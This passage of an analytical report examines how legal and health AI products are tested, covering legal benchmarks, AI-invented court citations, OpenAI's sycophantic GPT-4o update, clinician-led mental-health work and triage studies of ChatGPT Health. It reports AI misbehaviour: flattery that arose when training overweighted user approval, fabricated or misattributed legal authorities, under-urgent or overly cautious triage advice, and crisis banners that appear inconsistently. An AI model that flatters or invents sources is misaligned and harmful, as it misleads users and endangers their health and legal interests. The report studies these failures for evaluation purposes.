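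*Commit or Abstain?* (2026) cites a study of eight generations of ChatGPT models in which the rate of invented citations didn't fall consistently. GPT-5.1 had a higher rate than the best version of GPT-4o from mid-2024.

### What Thomson Reuters discloses

Thomson Reuters has a "Trust Team" of lawyers who test CoCounsel full-time or close to it. A lawyer designs a test based on how customers use a feature, then does the task by hand to produce an ideal response, and colleagues review both (Thomson Reuters, 2024). The company combines the lawyers' judgement with larger-scale automated testing (Alexander and Nodler, 2025).

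The newest version of this work is the CoCoBench benchmark. *When Legal AI Is Evaluated Like Legal Work, the Results Change* (Alexander, 2026) gives an example task in which a client has just received an antitrust complaint. CoCounsel has to identify the claims, research the law and possible defences, and write the client a memo. The task's author used to handle such cases as a partner at a large law firm.

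CoCoBench also addresses the *Robers* problem. It distinguishes invented authorities from real ones that don't support the claim, and partial support from none. Alexander thinks a misattributed claim may be more dangerous than an invented case, which is easy to spot once someone looks it up.

In one evaluation, lawyers reviewed CoCounsel's work on 50 tasks that would each take a person about six hours. They preferred its work to the expert's reference answer on nearly 40% of the tasks. This is impressive but, like the doctors' preferences in the OpenEvidence studies, it doesn't show how often the product is dangerously wrong. Alexander's post doesn't report how many citations fell into each of the benchmark's categories. The sample is also too small to support a strong claim, since by the 3/*n* rule from the discussion of medical scribes, even 50 tasks without a serious error would only rule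 out serious-error rates above about 6%.

CoCounsel has a defined use and expert testers, and its tests come much closer to domain-specific assurance than anything OpenAI asked of GPT-3 developers. However, it lacks a published limit on errors and an error count to compare with that limit. Hippocratic AI does publish error rates graded by harm, although there are problems with its figures.

### Harvey's benchmarks and its changes of model

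According to its help pages, Harvey tests the models it uses on its BigLaw Bench benchmark, inside the product, and in less structured trials. It repeats the evaluation after a model goes into use. Artificial Lawyer's *GPT-5 Tops Harvey's BigLaw Bench Eval* (2025) explains that the benchmark awards points for meeting a task's requirements and subtracts points for errors such as hallucinations. A separate score covers whether the sources are correct and verifiable.

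Harvey later released a much harder test, the Legal Agent Benchmark (LAB), which outsiders can run. It has more than 1,200 tasks in 24 practice areas. Each task has a short request like one from a law firm partner, a set of client files, and an average of about 50 pass-or-fail criteria. The model completes a task only if it meets every criterion. Harvey keeps some tasks secret so that developers can't train on them.

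Harvey (2026) reported that OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol scored 92.7% on BigLaw Bench but 2.5% on LAB. When Artificial Analysis (2026) ran its own version of LAB in July, the best model, Claude Fable 5, met 93.6% of the criteria but completed only 14.2% of the tasks.

This gap is largely arithmetic. If a task has 50 criteria and a model meets each with probability 0.936, independently of the others, it meets all 50 with probability

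0.936^50 ≈ 0.037,

or about 4%. Fable 5 did better than this, probably because its failures clustered in certain tasks or because some tasks had fewer criteria. To complete half of such tasks, a model would need to meet about 98.6% of the criteria. A lawyer who sees "93.6%" might reasonably assume that the work is nearly ready to send, when most of it still needs correction.

LAB doesn't measure danger very well either. Its criteria cover formatting as well as legal conclusions, so a memo can fail over a trivial formatting error. The reported results are a model's scores on set tasks, not a count of mistakes in the work Harvey's customers do.

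Harvey deserves credit for publishing tests, including BigLaw Bench, that its own suppliers and competitors can fail. It started with its own model, fine-tuned for law, but by spring 2025 general models from Google, xAI, OpenAI and Anthropic were all beating that model on BigLaw Bench, according to Sacra's *Harvey at $75M ARR* (2025). In May, Harvey (2025) announced that it was adding Anthropic's and Google's models to its platform. Digital Watch's *Harvey adds Google and Anthropic AI* reports that different models did best at different jobs, with Gemini 2.5 Pro good at drafting and o3 at complex pre-trial work. This fits the technical explanation for general models, since Harvey had strong commercial reasons to own a legal model but gave it up after general ones outscored it on Harvey's own benchmark.

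In August 2026 Harvey introduced Tenet, a research model it made by training Kimi K3 on about 1,750 legal tasks. Kimi K3 is a general model whose weights anyone can download. The training almost doubled the share of LAB tasks the model completed, raising it by nine percentage points. That implies a score of just under 20%, second among the models in Harvey's comparison. In a related project, Harvey trained another open model to extract information from large sets of documents. That model's citations scored 12 points higher than those of the strongest competitors, at about a tenth of the cost, and it learned to abstain when a question didn't apply to a document.

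Harvey's stated reasons for this work are performance, cost and letting law firms own their models. It doesn't list safety, although better citations and declining to answer some questions would both make a legal tool safer.

### Invented citations in court

Damien Charlotin, a lawyer and data scientist, keeps a database of decisions in which a court found or implied that someone had relied on material invented by AI. It listed about 712 decisions in late December 2025, roughly 90% of them from that year, according to Bloomberg Government's *AI-Faked Cases Become Core Issue Irritating Overworked Judges* (2025). By early May 2026, it listed 1,398. On 10 October it listed 2,184, including 1,492 in the United States, according to Vaquill (2026).

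The list grew by about five decisions a day both before and after May, so the problem was large but no longer clearly accelerating. The list is incomplete, though, because courts miss some false citations and Charlotin misses some decisions.

Usually nobody knows which tool was responsible. Of the 50 most recent decisions in the May version, 46 didn't identify one. One of the others named "Claude or ChatGPT", and three named legal products:

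| Case | Tool listed | Invented cases | Penalty for the lawyer |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Jimenez-Fogarty v. Fogarty* | LexisNexis | 7 | $2,500 |
| *Chaney v. Transdev Services* | Lexis+ (Protégé) | 3 | $2,500 |
| *Hill v. Workday* | CoCounsel | 1 | $1,001 |

Three cases can't show that legal products cause a large share of the problem. Afane and colleagues say the incidents reported by the time of their study came largely from consumer models. A lawyer in trouble may also prefer to blame a respected product, or may have used it alongside a chatbot. Still, there are other similar reports. *Commit or Abstain?* describes a federal court's October 2026 review of filings whose author admitted taking legal propositions from a Westlaw AI tool without confirming them.

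In 28 of the 50 decisions, the person who had used AI was representing themselves. These people have no professional to check the answer and probably no Westlaw subscription, so vendors' care over legal products does little for them. They are in a similar position to someone who asks ChatGPT about their medication.

Courts punish lawyers more severely for citing invented cases than they used to. On 24 November 2026 the Supreme Court of Ohio indefinitely suspended a lawyer for dishonesty about citing four invented cases and for other violations (Court News Ohio, *Attorney Suspended for Fake AI Cases, Other Ethics Violations*, 2026).

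### Who asks for evidence

Sanctions give lawyers a strong reason to check citations, which gives vendors a reason to make checking easier. Thomson Reuters has made easier checking the selling point of its rebuilt CoCounsel, which it calls "fiduciary-grade". Steptoe, a law firm, explains that every citation should lead to a linked source the lawyer can open and read. Proposed rules would give lawyers another reason to check. *Commit or Abstain?* reports that California's state bar has proposed requiring lawyers to verify that the authorities they cite exist and are accurate, and that Texas has proposed a similar requirement for anyone who signs a filing.

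None of this requires a vendor to publish an error rate. The proposed rules concern the filing, and a lawyer can comply by reading every source, however unreliable the software. Links also don't help with omissions, such as the state laws that Lexis+ AI missed.

The evidence is much better for electronic discovery, in which lawyers use software to search huge collections of emails and files for documents they must hand over to the other side. *From Process to Evidence* (2026) describes studies of other legal AI tools as few, narrow and slow to appear, but calls electronic discovery a well-studied task with established methods for assessing reliability. For example, lawyers can read a random sample of the documents the software rejected and estimate how many relevant ones it missed.

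Testing probably differs between electronic discovery and legal research tools because, in discovery, the opposing party wants the documents and can ask a judge to examine how the search was done. Nobody in a comparable position asks a vendor how often its research tool misstates a case. Specialisation can't explain the difference, since both kinds of tool have the same customers, serve the same profession and in some cases come from the same companies.

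Buyers can create some of the same pressure. The questions in the Vals AI study came from six large law firms, which presumably wanted to know how well the products they were paying for worked. General AI companies will increasingly face these customers too. Ambrogi (2026), in *Microsoft Launches Copilot for Legal*, counts Microsoft as the fourth AI giant to build a set of legal products in five months. But the largest publishers were able to stay out of the Vals AI comparison of research tools, which suggests buyers weren't yet insisting on independent results. Insurers that cover law firms for negligence could insist on them by charging more to firms whose software has no measured error rate.

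The legal market is evidence against the idea that labs do little domain-specific assurance mainly because their products are general. Legal vendors have narrow products and expert staff, and they test specific legal tasks more closely than the labs' system cards do. But with no one entitled to demand proof from them, they, like the labs, have mostly published benchmark scores and left users to catch the remaining errors. Medicine and law also differ in other ways. A wrong drug dose can kill someone before anyone notices, while an opposing lawyer and a judge both have a chance to catch a false citation, so hospitals might ask for more evidence than law firms even if no standard required it.

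## Health and mental-health safety work on ChatGPT, 2025 to 2026

No hospital safety officer or opposing lawyer checks ChatGPT's reply when someone asks about a symptom or a suicidal thought, so most of the testing falls to OpenAI. The company began testing much more in 2025, after a mistake that it explained in unusual detail.

### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

A flattering version of GPT-4o reached all ChatGPT users on 25 April 2025. It agreed with almost anything, fuelled people's anger and encouraged them to act on impulse. OpenAI began withdrawing it three days later.

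OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) traces the problem to the "reward signals" that score the model's replies during training on qualities such as correctness, safety and whether users like them. The April update added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI's early assessment was that this and several other changes had together weakened the main signal, which had been limiting flattery.

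An example with invented scores shows how that can happen. Suppose an honest reply scores 0.8 for quality and 0.5 for approval, and a flattering one scores 0.5 and 0.9. If approval counts for 30% of the reward and quality for the rest, the honest reply wins by 0.71 to 0.62. If approval counts for 50%, the flattering reply wins by 0.70 to 0.65. A lab can therefore end up with a flattering model without wanting one, by putting a little too much weight on what users like.

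OpenAI had several chances to catch the problem before launch. The new version did well in automated tests, and the small group of users who tried it liked it, but some expert testers said the model "felt" slightly off. OpenAI launched it anyway because of the users' reaction, and later said that launching it was the wrong decision.

The tests that could block a launch mostly covered harm by malicious users. OpenAI also tested answers to questions about suicide and health, but it had no launch test for flattery. Its researchers were studying emotional reliance, but their work wasn't yet part of the release process. OpenAI wrote that the use of ChatGPT for deeply personal advice "wasn't a primary focus" at the time, and that it had seen less such use a year earlier.

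This is some of the most direct evidence for the thesis because it comes from the company itself. OpenAI's strictest checks were for malicious users and forbidden requests, and they missed bad advice to ordinary users. OpenAI already knew about this danger. In 2021 it warned in its documentation about people asking a chatbot whether they were having a medical emergency. According to Rohrer, the company also worried that a bot might encourage a depressed user to commit suicide.

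The episode also shows a drawback of selling one product to everyone. OpenAI conceded in its first statement on the update, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, that a single default personality can't suit 500 million weekly users. A change that made the model slightly more pleasant for someone planning a holiday also reached people experiencing mania.

OpenAI promised to add tests for flattery, to treat problems with a model's behaviour as reasons to block a launch, and to give personal advice more weight in its safety work.

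### Lawsuits over suicides

The parents of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old who died by suicide in April 2025, sued OpenAI that August, alleging that ChatGPT had encouraged him. Other cases followed. OpenAI reported in *An update on our mental health-related work* (27 February 2026) that a court had coordinated a number of mental-health cases into one proceeding in California. The plaintiffs' lawyers had told the court they intended to file more, and the court had not yet assigned a judge to the combined proceeding. Coordinating the cases doesn't settle whether OpenAI was at fault in any of them.

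### The October 2025 work with clinicians

OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations* (October 2025) describes work with more than 170 psychiatrists, psychologists and primary care practitioners. OpenAI staff wrote guides to good and bad replies, and outside experts reviewed the definitions. OpenAI then retrained the model and measured the results. The report gives figures for three kinds of distress.

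| | Psychosis or mania | Suicide and self-harm | Emotional reliance on ChatGPT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weekly users who show possible signs | 0.07% | 0.15% | 0.15% |
| Estimated fall in undesired replies in real use | 65% | 65% | 80% |
| Fall according to clinicians, compared with GPT-4o | 39% | 52% | 42% |
| Compliance on OpenAI's hard test, before and after | 27%, 92% | 77%, 91% | 50%, 97% |

The percentages of users are tiny, but Sam Altman put ChatGPT's weekly users at about 800 million (Health Tech World, *ChatGPT discloses data on users exhibiting suicidal ideation or psychosis symptoms*, 2025). At that scale, about 560,000 people a week show possible signs of psychosis or mania, and about 1.2 million have conversations that explicitly indicate possible suicidal plans or intent. Some people are in both groups.

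Small detection errors can distort these estimates because the conversations are so rare. Suppose 700 of every million users show signs of psychosis or mania. A detector that finds 80% of them and wrongly flags one in 1,000 other users would flag 560 people correctly and 999 by mistake. The resulting estimate would be 0.16%, more than double the true rate of 0.07%. OpenAI acknowledges this difficulty and says its figures may change materially.

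The improvement is probably real, but its size depends on the measure. The hard tests, like OpenAI's refusal tests, use cases that the company's existing models handled badly, so a new model with different weaknesses would score better on them even if it were no better overall. The clinicians' ratings are more convincing. They cover more than 1,800 replies and show a smaller improvement, although the comparison was with GPT-4o, not the August version of GPT-5. The clinicians agreed with one another only 71% to 77% of the time about whether a reply was acceptable.

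OpenAI published how much the rate of undesired replies fell in real use, but not the starting rate. A 65% fall could take the rate from 10% to 3.5% or from 1% to 0.35%, and anyone deciding whether ChatGPT is safe enough for a person with psychosis would need to know which.

OpenAI added tests for emotional reliance and for mental-health emergencies other than suicide to the standard set it runs before releases. Its addendum to the GPT-5 system card lists both under "disallowed content", next to hate and sexual material, and an AI grader checks whether each reply breaks the company's policies. OpenAI therefore tested the new areas with the same method it used for refusals. The difference is that clinicians helped define a good reply, which is often long and supportive. The updated model replied better to people in distress but did slightly worse on a test of short factual questions, where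 its share of false answers rose from 49% to 52%.

Some dangers become clear only over many messages. By February 2026 OpenAI was developing tests that simulate long conversations about mental health. Its later work on recognising such risks covered only self-harm and harm to others, but OpenAI said it might try similar methods in biology and cybersecurity. Safety work on an everyday use of ChatGPT may therefore also help with catastrophic risks.

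Outside researchers tested the same kind of judgement in *Single-turn emergency psychiatric triage across 15 frontier AI chatbots* (Weilnhammer, Luettgau and colleagues, 2026), using 112 written cases at four levels of urgency. The 15 models, three of them from OpenAI, recommended too little urgency in 23 of 415 responses to emergencies (5.5%), each time advising an assessment within 24 to 48 hours. These responses often noted that the person was deteriorating but gave weight to the absence of a standard warning sign, such as active suicidal intent.

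Of 786 wrong answers, 763 were too cautious, and the models were right about only a fifth of the cases that needed an assessment within a week. The 5.5% figure is also uncertain, with a 95% interval from 1.8% to 15.9%, because the responses came from only 28 emergency cases. Each model also received a message that contained every relevant fact and typically ran to more than 500 words, and people in crisis seldom write such messages.

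### How HealthBench scores an answer

OpenAI's main test for ordinary health questions is HealthBench, released in May 2025. Ramaswamy and colleagues explain in the triage study's *Peer Review File* that 262 physicians listed types of situation, which became 5,000 test conversations.

Physicians also wrote a rubric for each conversation. Each criterion carries points, which are negative if it describes something harmful. An AI model decides which criteria a reply meets, and the score is the points earned divided by the most a reply could earn. Here is an invented rubric for the woman whose chest has felt tight since lunch:

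| Criterion | Points | Reply A | Reply B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Says which signs mean she should call an ambulance | +10 | Yes | No |
| Asks about her age, heart disease and other symptoms | +6 | No | Yes |
| Suggests what to tell a doctor | +5 | No | Yes |
| Explains possible causes in plain language | +4 | Yes | Yes |
| Says it is nothing serious without knowing enough | −8 | No | No |
| Score out of 25 | | 14 (56%) | 15 (60%) |

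Reply B scores higher even though it leaves out the advice most likely to save her life. If it had also told her the tightness was nothing serious, its score would have dropped to 7 points, or 28%.

This kind of scoring is far better than a multiple-choice exam for judging a conversation, because it gives credit for asking a sensible question or explaining a risk clearly. But an average score can't show how often a model makes a dangerous mistake. A model that loses a few points for style in every conversation could have the same average as one that answers most conversations perfectly but misses every heart attack.

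HealthBench also can't fully capture how people behave when they ask a model for health advice, because its conversations are written in advance. In *Insights from CODEX Director Sumant Ranji, MD, SFHM*, Ranji describes a study in which a language model gave accurate triage advice on its own but did much worse when real people supplied the information. People left out details or misread the first answer, and the model sometimes gave too much weight to a single word.

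OpenAI's *Improving health intelligence in ChatGPT* (June 2026) compares physicians' answers to typical health questions with answers from several models. The physicians had unlimited time and internet access but no AI. A separate panel reviewed 3,500 responses. It rated GPT-5.5 Instant, which free users get, above the physicians on every criterion and found that the model missed fewer warning signs than they did.

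That is a strong result for a free product, even though OpenAI ran the comparison itself. It doesn't show that ChatGPT is safer than seeing a doctor, who can examine the patient in person. OpenAI also reported that the share of health replies with at least one suspected factual error had fallen by 71% in two months but, as with the mental-health figures, it didn't say what the share was.

### ChatGPT Health and Health in ChatGPT

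On 7 January 2026, OpenAI announced ChatGPT Health, a separate space within ChatGPT where people could connect their medical records and fitness apps. It opened to a small group of users outside the UK, Switzerland and the European Economic Area. According to OpenAI's *Introducing ChatGPT Health* (2026), more than 230 million people were already asking ChatGPT about health and wellness every week. Healthcare Dive reports OpenAI's finding that most health conversations take place outside normal clinic hours.

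More than 260 physicians had worked with the company over two years and given feedback on model replies over 600,000 times. They advised, for example, on how strongly a reply should urge someone to see a doctor, and their rubrics shaped the tests for the model behind the product.

Six months later OpenAI ended the separation between the health space and other conversations. *Launching Health in ChatGPT* (2026) explains that more than 70% of health conversations among people with access had taken place outside the health space. For example, someone looking for a recipe might mention an allergy without thinking of it as a medical question. The new version, for adults in the US, lets ChatGPT use connected records in any conversation, with the user's permission. Physicians tested it extensively before release, including how the model handled connected health data.

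The January product was the closest OpenAI had come to a bounded consumer health tool. A safety case could have specified its separate space, which had its own memory and data, as the operating environment. The July product's operating environment is all of ChatGPT. Removing the separate space was reasonable because most people avoided it, so evidence about its safety would have protected few of them. But the change is a clear case of demand for a general product making assurance harder, and that demand came from users as much as from the company.

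### The triage study

Two days after the January announcement, Ramaswamy and colleagues at Mount Sinai, a hospital system in New York, began testing ChatGPT Health. They wrote two versions of each of 30 medical scenarios, one with only symptoms and history and one that added findings such as lab results. Three physicians assigned each of the 60 cases to one of four levels of urgency, from monitoring at home to going to the emergency department immediately.

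The team then varied four details: the patient's race, the patient's sex, whether a friend or relative had played down the symptoms, and whether the patient faced a barrier to care, such as a lack of insurance. Each detail had two options, which made 16 conditions, so the 60 cases produced 960 responses.

ChatGPT Health performed worst on the most and least urgent cases. It recommended too little urgency in 52% of responses to emergencies and too much in 65% of responses to cases that people could safely monitor at home, though it never advised going to the emergency department in the home cases. In borderline cases, the recommendation changed in 13% of responses when the prompt included a relative's reassurance or a similar remark, compared with 3% without one. About half of all changes were toward less urgent care. The team found no significant effect of race or sex, but the study was too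 small to rule one out.

The 52% comes from four of the 60 cases, and Ramaswamy and colleagues break it down in their supplement:

| Emergency | Symptoms only | With test results |
|---|---|---|
| Asthma attack | 15 of 16 missed | 13 of 16 missed |
| Diabetic ketoacidosis (a dangerous build-up of acid in the blood) | 0 of 16 missed | 5 of 16 missed |

ChatGPT Health identified signs of trouble in the asthma patient but treated his ability to speak in full sentences as a good sign. The diabetic patient's lab results, some of which it described as reassuring, seem to have made it less cautious.

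One reviewer pointed out that the model faced fewer than 960 independent tests if most of the variations didn't affect its answers. Hippocratic AI's test calls have the same problem.

### Inconsistent crisis messages

ChatGPT Health could show a "Help is available" banner with a link to the 988 crisis line. The team tested the banner with seven scenarios about suicidal thoughts, again using two versions of each and 16 conditions. The banner appeared in 41 of 224 responses.

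The clearest failure involved a 27-year-old man who had thought about taking a lot of pills. The banner appeared all 16 times when his message had no lab results, but never when it included normal results, even though his risk was the same. In both versions, ChatGPT Health told him to see a doctor within 24 to 48 hours.

Ramaswamy and colleagues also describe the pattern as inverted, with the banner appearing more reliably for people who hadn't thought of a method. Their figures support this only weakly. The banner appeared in 16 of 96 responses (17%) to people who had a method in mind and 25 of 128 (20%) to the others. (The paper and its supplement differ on which scenarios name a method, but the totals are the same either way.) "Inconsistent" is a fairer description, and inconsistency is still a serious problem because people may need the safeguard only once.

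### OpenAI's reply and the retests

OpenAI welcomed independent research but told Pulse, a magazine for British GPs, that the study didn't reflect how people typically use ChatGPT Health, and that the company continually updates the model. The first objection has some merit, because Ramaswamy and colleagues instructed the model to rely only on the message and pick one of four letters, even if it would normally ask a question first. A reviewer raised this before publication, and they listed it as a limitation.

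Fraile Navarro, Sheng and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluation format, not only model capability, shapes measured triage failure*, tested how much the format mattered. They gave the 60 cases, without the 16 variations, to six newer models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. They couldn't test ChatGPT Health itself because OpenAI didn't offer it in Australia, where most of them work. On the four emergency cases, the results depended heavily on how the models had to answer:

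| Wording of the case | Form of the answer | Too little urgency |
|---|---|---|
| Original | One letter, with an explanation | 17% |
| Original | Free text | 35% |
| Rewritten as a patient might put it | Free text | 50% |
| Rewritten as a patient might put it | One letter | 21% |

Many of the free-text answers were sensible, even though they look worst. For the diabetic patient without test results, a typical answer said that this looked like ketoacidosis and advised him to check his glucose and ketones now, and to go to the emergency department if they were high or he couldn't check. The AI graders had to assign such answers to one of four categories and often chose "within 24 to 48 hours". Across all 60 cases, 60% of the free-text answers similarly depended on information the model didn't have.

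In an earlier version of this retest, Fraile Navarro and colleagues argued that the models perform better in natural conversation, but they withdrew that general claim when the fuller experiment didn't support it. They also found that the asthma case remained difficult in every format. The physician who checked a sample of the answers doubted that the patient needed the emergency department. If the physician is right, most of the 52% reflects a disagreement about how urgent that one case was.

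The retest therefore weakens the headline figure considerably, but it doesn't show that ChatGPT Health was safe. The six models were newer and ran without the rest of the product. The retest also didn't examine the crisis-banner failures, which don't depend on how a grader reads an answer.

Other tests suggest that general models have improved since 2023. *Comparison of Diagnostic and Triage Accuracy of Ada Health and WebMD* rated ChatGPT 3.5's triage advice unsafe for 15 of 37 emergency department patients, compared with eight for ChatGPT 4.0 and five for Ada, a specialised symptom checker. A test of newer models, *Clinical accuracy, safety, triage, and test-retest consistency of general-purpose large language models*, found that ChatGPT-5.5 understated the urgency of seven of 150 respiratory questions, including the four high-risk ones mentioned earlier.

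### What "greater than 99%" would mean

OpenAI made a much stronger claim at a briefing in July 2026. Its head of health products, Ashley Alexander, said the latest GPT-5 models correctly recommended immediate emergency care more than 99% of the time and avoided sending people to emergency care unnecessarily 99% of the time. Fierce Healthcare's *OpenAI makes Health in ChatGPT widely available, moving deeper into consumer health* reports these figures without giving the number or difficulty of the cases behind them. By the 3/*n* rule, OpenAI would need about 300 emergencies without a single miss to support the first figure.

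Even if the figures are right, their significance depends on how many people ask ChatGPT about health. By July, 300 million people were doing so each week. If each asked one question and one in 1,000 had an emergency, 300,000 questions a week would come from people having an emergency.

- Of the 300,000 emergencies, ChatGPT would miss about 3,000 a week.
- Of the other 299.7 million people, it would wrongly send about 3 million to the emergency department, roughly ten for every person it sent there correctly.

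The real number of false alarms is probably much lower, because most health questions don't resemble emergencies. But two 99% figures don't show whether a product is safe enough, and OpenAI has not published a limit for missed emergencies or needless trips.

### Intended use and the FDA

American law treats software as a medical device if its maker intends it for diagnosing, treating or preventing disease. Since 2016 it has exempted some software that supports medical decisions, but only when the user is a health professional. It also exempts software that encourages a healthy lifestyle and is unrelated to diagnosis or treatment. Neither exemption clearly covers a chatbot that tells a patient whether to go to hospital.

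In practice the FDA has left simple symptom checkers alone. In its 2022 policy on medical software, the agency said it didn't intend to enforce device rules against programs that use a checklist of common symptoms to list possible conditions and advise when to see a doctor. ChatGPT does something similar through open conversation, so it's unclear how far that policy protects it. OpenAI didn't mention FDA review in either launch announcement, and instead released both products with a statement about their purpose. It said ChatGPT Health was "not intended for diagnosis or treatment", and its executives repeated this at the July briefing.

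The law's reliance on intended use makes sense for a scalpel or a blood test, whose purpose is fairly obvious. But the maker of a general-purpose assistant can describe a modest purpose while knowing that millions of people use the product for something riskier.

The disclaimer doesn't fully protect OpenAI, because a product's design and marketing also count as evidence of intended use. OpenAI has written that physicians helped shape how urgently ChatGPT Health encourages people to see a clinician, and has told reporters how accurately its models refer emergencies. A regulator could reasonably call that triage. Fear of device law evidently didn't stop OpenAI from advertising good results, though it may help explain why the company published so little detail. The first launch also left out Britain and most of Europe, possibly because of device law or privacy law there.

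### Assurance, and what brought it about

OpenAI's health work now includes many parts of domain-specific assurance. Clinicians define good and bad replies, and the company tests new models against those definitions, then monitors real use. This is far more than OpenAI asked of GPT-3 developers, and the monitoring covers more people than any hospital could. The work on distress comes closest to domain-specific assurance, because OpenAI defined specific kinds of failure and measured them before and after a change.

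This work still falls short because OpenAI has not published a maximum acceptable rate for any serious error and outsiders can't check most of the results. Without a maximum rate, readers can see that ChatGPT is improving but can't tell whether it is safe enough. TechTarget's *First study of ChatGPT Health questions triage efficacy* quotes Isaac Kohane, who chairs biomedical informatics at Harvard Medical School, as saying of the triage study that independent evaluation "should be routine, not optional".

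Harm to users and the embarrassment that followed were probably the main reasons for the mental-health tests. OpenAI had researchers studying emotional reliance before April 2025 but hadn't made their work part of its release process. Within days of withdrawing the update, it promised to do more. The Raine family sued almost four months later, so lawsuits can't explain the promise, but they may well have affected how quickly OpenAI kept it and how many clinicians it hired.

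The health work began well before the flattering update, as OpenAI had been working with physicians for two years by January 2026. It was more likely a response to demand, since health was one of the most common uses of ChatGPT and OpenAI had good reason to want to keep those users. OpenAI offers its strongest health model to paying customers, and people who have connected their medical records are less likely to switch to a rival. The company says it doesn't use the connected information to target ads, so any commercial benefit has to come in other ways.

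This fits the earlier cost model better than the thesis, since by 2025 health was both popular enough and risky enough to be worth checking. Commercial pressure first led OpenAI to build a product for everyone, and later gave it a reason to test that product's most popular risky use. It also seems to have favored publishing results that help sell the product, such as a comparison in which ChatGPT beats doctors, over results that don't, such as a count of missed heart attacks.

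In July 2026 a Florida man sued OpenAI, claiming that ChatGPT's advice had delayed his treatment for a pulmonary embolism, a blood clot in the lungs. He asked for damages and for a court order stopping OpenAI from operating ChatGPT Health until independent evaluators had found it safe. Alexander replied that blaming chatbots entirely for people's medical decisions oversimplifies those decisions and risks keeping a useful tool from people who can't easily see a doctor. She may be right about the benefits, but the man is asking for the kind of evidence that an English GP practice can already demand from the supplier of its note-taking software.

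## Rules for high-risk uses and access by verified users, 2024 to 2026

A start-up that builds a medical chatbot on a lab's model has to follow the lab's usage policy. Anthropic and OpenAI both have special rules for products that give medical or legal advice. A start-up can usually launch such a product without showing it to the lab first, so it is mostly left to apply these rules itself.

### Anthropic's rules

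Anthropic's *Usage Policy* (2024), which took effect that June, listed seven kinds of high-risk use: law, healthcare, insurance, finance, employment and housing, academic testing and admissions, and automated journalism. A business that used Claude for one of these had two extra duties. A qualified professional in the field had to review advice and decisions before the business issued them, and the business had to tell its customers that it was using AI. The business was also responsible for accuracy.

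From the start, the duty to review covered only advice to consumers or the public and decisions about an individual, so it did not apply when a law firm used Claude for an internal memo.

In August 2025 Anthropic said that the high-risk rules applied only to consumer-facing outputs, as Neowin's *Anthropic updates policy to tackle new agentic AI risks* reports. For human review, this mostly repeated the 2024 text, but the disclosure rule became narrower. Under the new wording, preserved by ConductAtlas, a site that tracks changes to companies' terms, a business had to disclose its use of AI if it presented the model's output directly to people. If a lender used Claude to help turn down a loan and then sent the applicant an ordinary letter, the 2024 text required the lender to mention AI, but the later text, read literally, did not.

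The current version of Anthropic's *Usage Policy* took effect on 12 November 2026, according to ConductAtlas' *Anthropic API Usage Policy*. It now covers eleven areas: legal advice, medicine, finance, credit, insurance, housing, employment, education and credentials, access to healthcare, public benefits, and legal status and adjudication. Automated journalism is no longer on the list. The definitions are more exact than before. Medicine, for example, includes changing a dose and interpreting someone's symptoms to triage them.

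A qualified person with the authority to change each recommendation must "meaningfully review" it before someone receives it as advice or a business acts on it. The reviewer needs relevant training or experience, and a licence if the law requires one for the work. Anyone who receives the advice or is the subject of the decision must be told that AI helped to produce it, which restores the lender's duty to tell the loan applicant.

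The rules exempt wellness tips, internal drafts, explanations of a diagnosis that a qualified person has already given, and general information that the product doesn't apply to the person's circumstances. An insurer can let Claude pay a claim without human review, but a human must review any decision to refuse a claim or pay only part of it. This is a sensible way to protect customers, since a mistaken payment mainly hurts the insurer.

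The new text also covers machines that act on a model's output without human approval. If Claude controls a drug pump, the pump or a separate controller must enforce the maximum dose, and a qualified person must be able to stop the pump at any time. This is closer to ordinary safety engineering than the rules on advice are, because the dose limit works even if the model is wrong and nobody notices.

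### OpenAI's rule on licensed advice

OpenAI revised its policies in January 2024 to give more guidance for each service. Its rules for developers on the API then barred tailored legal, medical or financial advice unless a qualified professional reviewed it and the product disclosed the use of AI.

In October 2025 OpenAI replaced the separate rules with one set for all its products. The new rules barred anyone from using its services to provide "tailored advice that requires a license", such as legal or medical advice, unless a licensed professional was suitably involved. OpenAI said its models' behavior had not changed. Karan Singhal, who leads its health AI team, wrote that ChatGPT had never been a substitute for professional advice but would continue to help people understand legal and health information, according to Bloomberg Government's *ChatGPT Terms Act as Liability Shield for Doling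 Out Legal Advice*.

The universal wording was awkward for OpenAI because ChatGPT was popular for health questions. Someone who asked ChatGPT whether to see a doctor about a tight chest was arguably using it to get tailored medical advice with no professional involved. Ten weeks later, OpenAI announced ChatGPT Health.

The version that took effect on 20 November 2026 removes the difficulty. OpenAI now prohibits "building or offering AI tools that provide others with tailored advice" that requires a licence unless, as before, a licensed professional is appropriately involved. The woman isn't building or offering anything, so she can ask what she likes. Customers also may not state or imply that the AI holds professional credentials.

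OpenAI's summary of the changes, *November 2026 Usage Policies update* (2026), doesn't mention licensed advice. The closest item is a line about clarifying "requirements for high-stakes uses". Those requirements now cover actions, transactions and submissions as well as decisions. A customer needs human review before automating any that could materially affect a person's rights or safety in fields such as medicine, law and housing. OpenAI doesn't require the reviewer to be qualified in the field.

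### The same advice from two products

Suppose a start-up sells a symptom checker that runs on a lab's model. A woman with tightness in her chest enters her symptoms, and the checker tells her to go to the emergency department. She then asks the lab's own assistant and gets the same advice, word for word.

| Where she gets the advice | Who has to supply a qualified reviewer |
|---|---|
| Start-up's checker, built on Claude | The start-up, before she sees the advice |
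| Claude | Nobody |
| Start-up's checker, built on an OpenAI model | The start-up, if the advice requires a licence |
| ChatGPT | Nobody |

Under Anthropic's policy, the start-up is interpreting her symptoms to triage her, so a qualified person must read the reply before she sees it. When she asks Claude directly, she is the "user", which Anthropic defines as anyone who submits inputs to its products. She isn't giving a recommendation to anyone else, and the policy doesn't require Anthropic to find a reviewer for her.

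OpenAI's rule leaves more room for interpretation. It is unclear whether telling someone to go to hospital requires a licence, and the answer may vary by place. "Appropriate involvement" could mean that a doctor reads every reply, or only that doctors helped to design and test the checker. The policy governs customers' use of OpenAI's services, so it doesn't oblige OpenAI to meet any standard. OpenAI could still say that it meets the looser reading, since hundreds of physicians have worked on ChatGPT's health answers.

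The labs therefore don't bind themselves to these rules, and the amount of review required gives them a reason not to. About 300 million people ask ChatGPT about health each week. If each asked one question and a clinician spent three minutes reviewing the reply, the reviews would take 15 million hours a week, which is the full-time work of about 375,000 clinicians.

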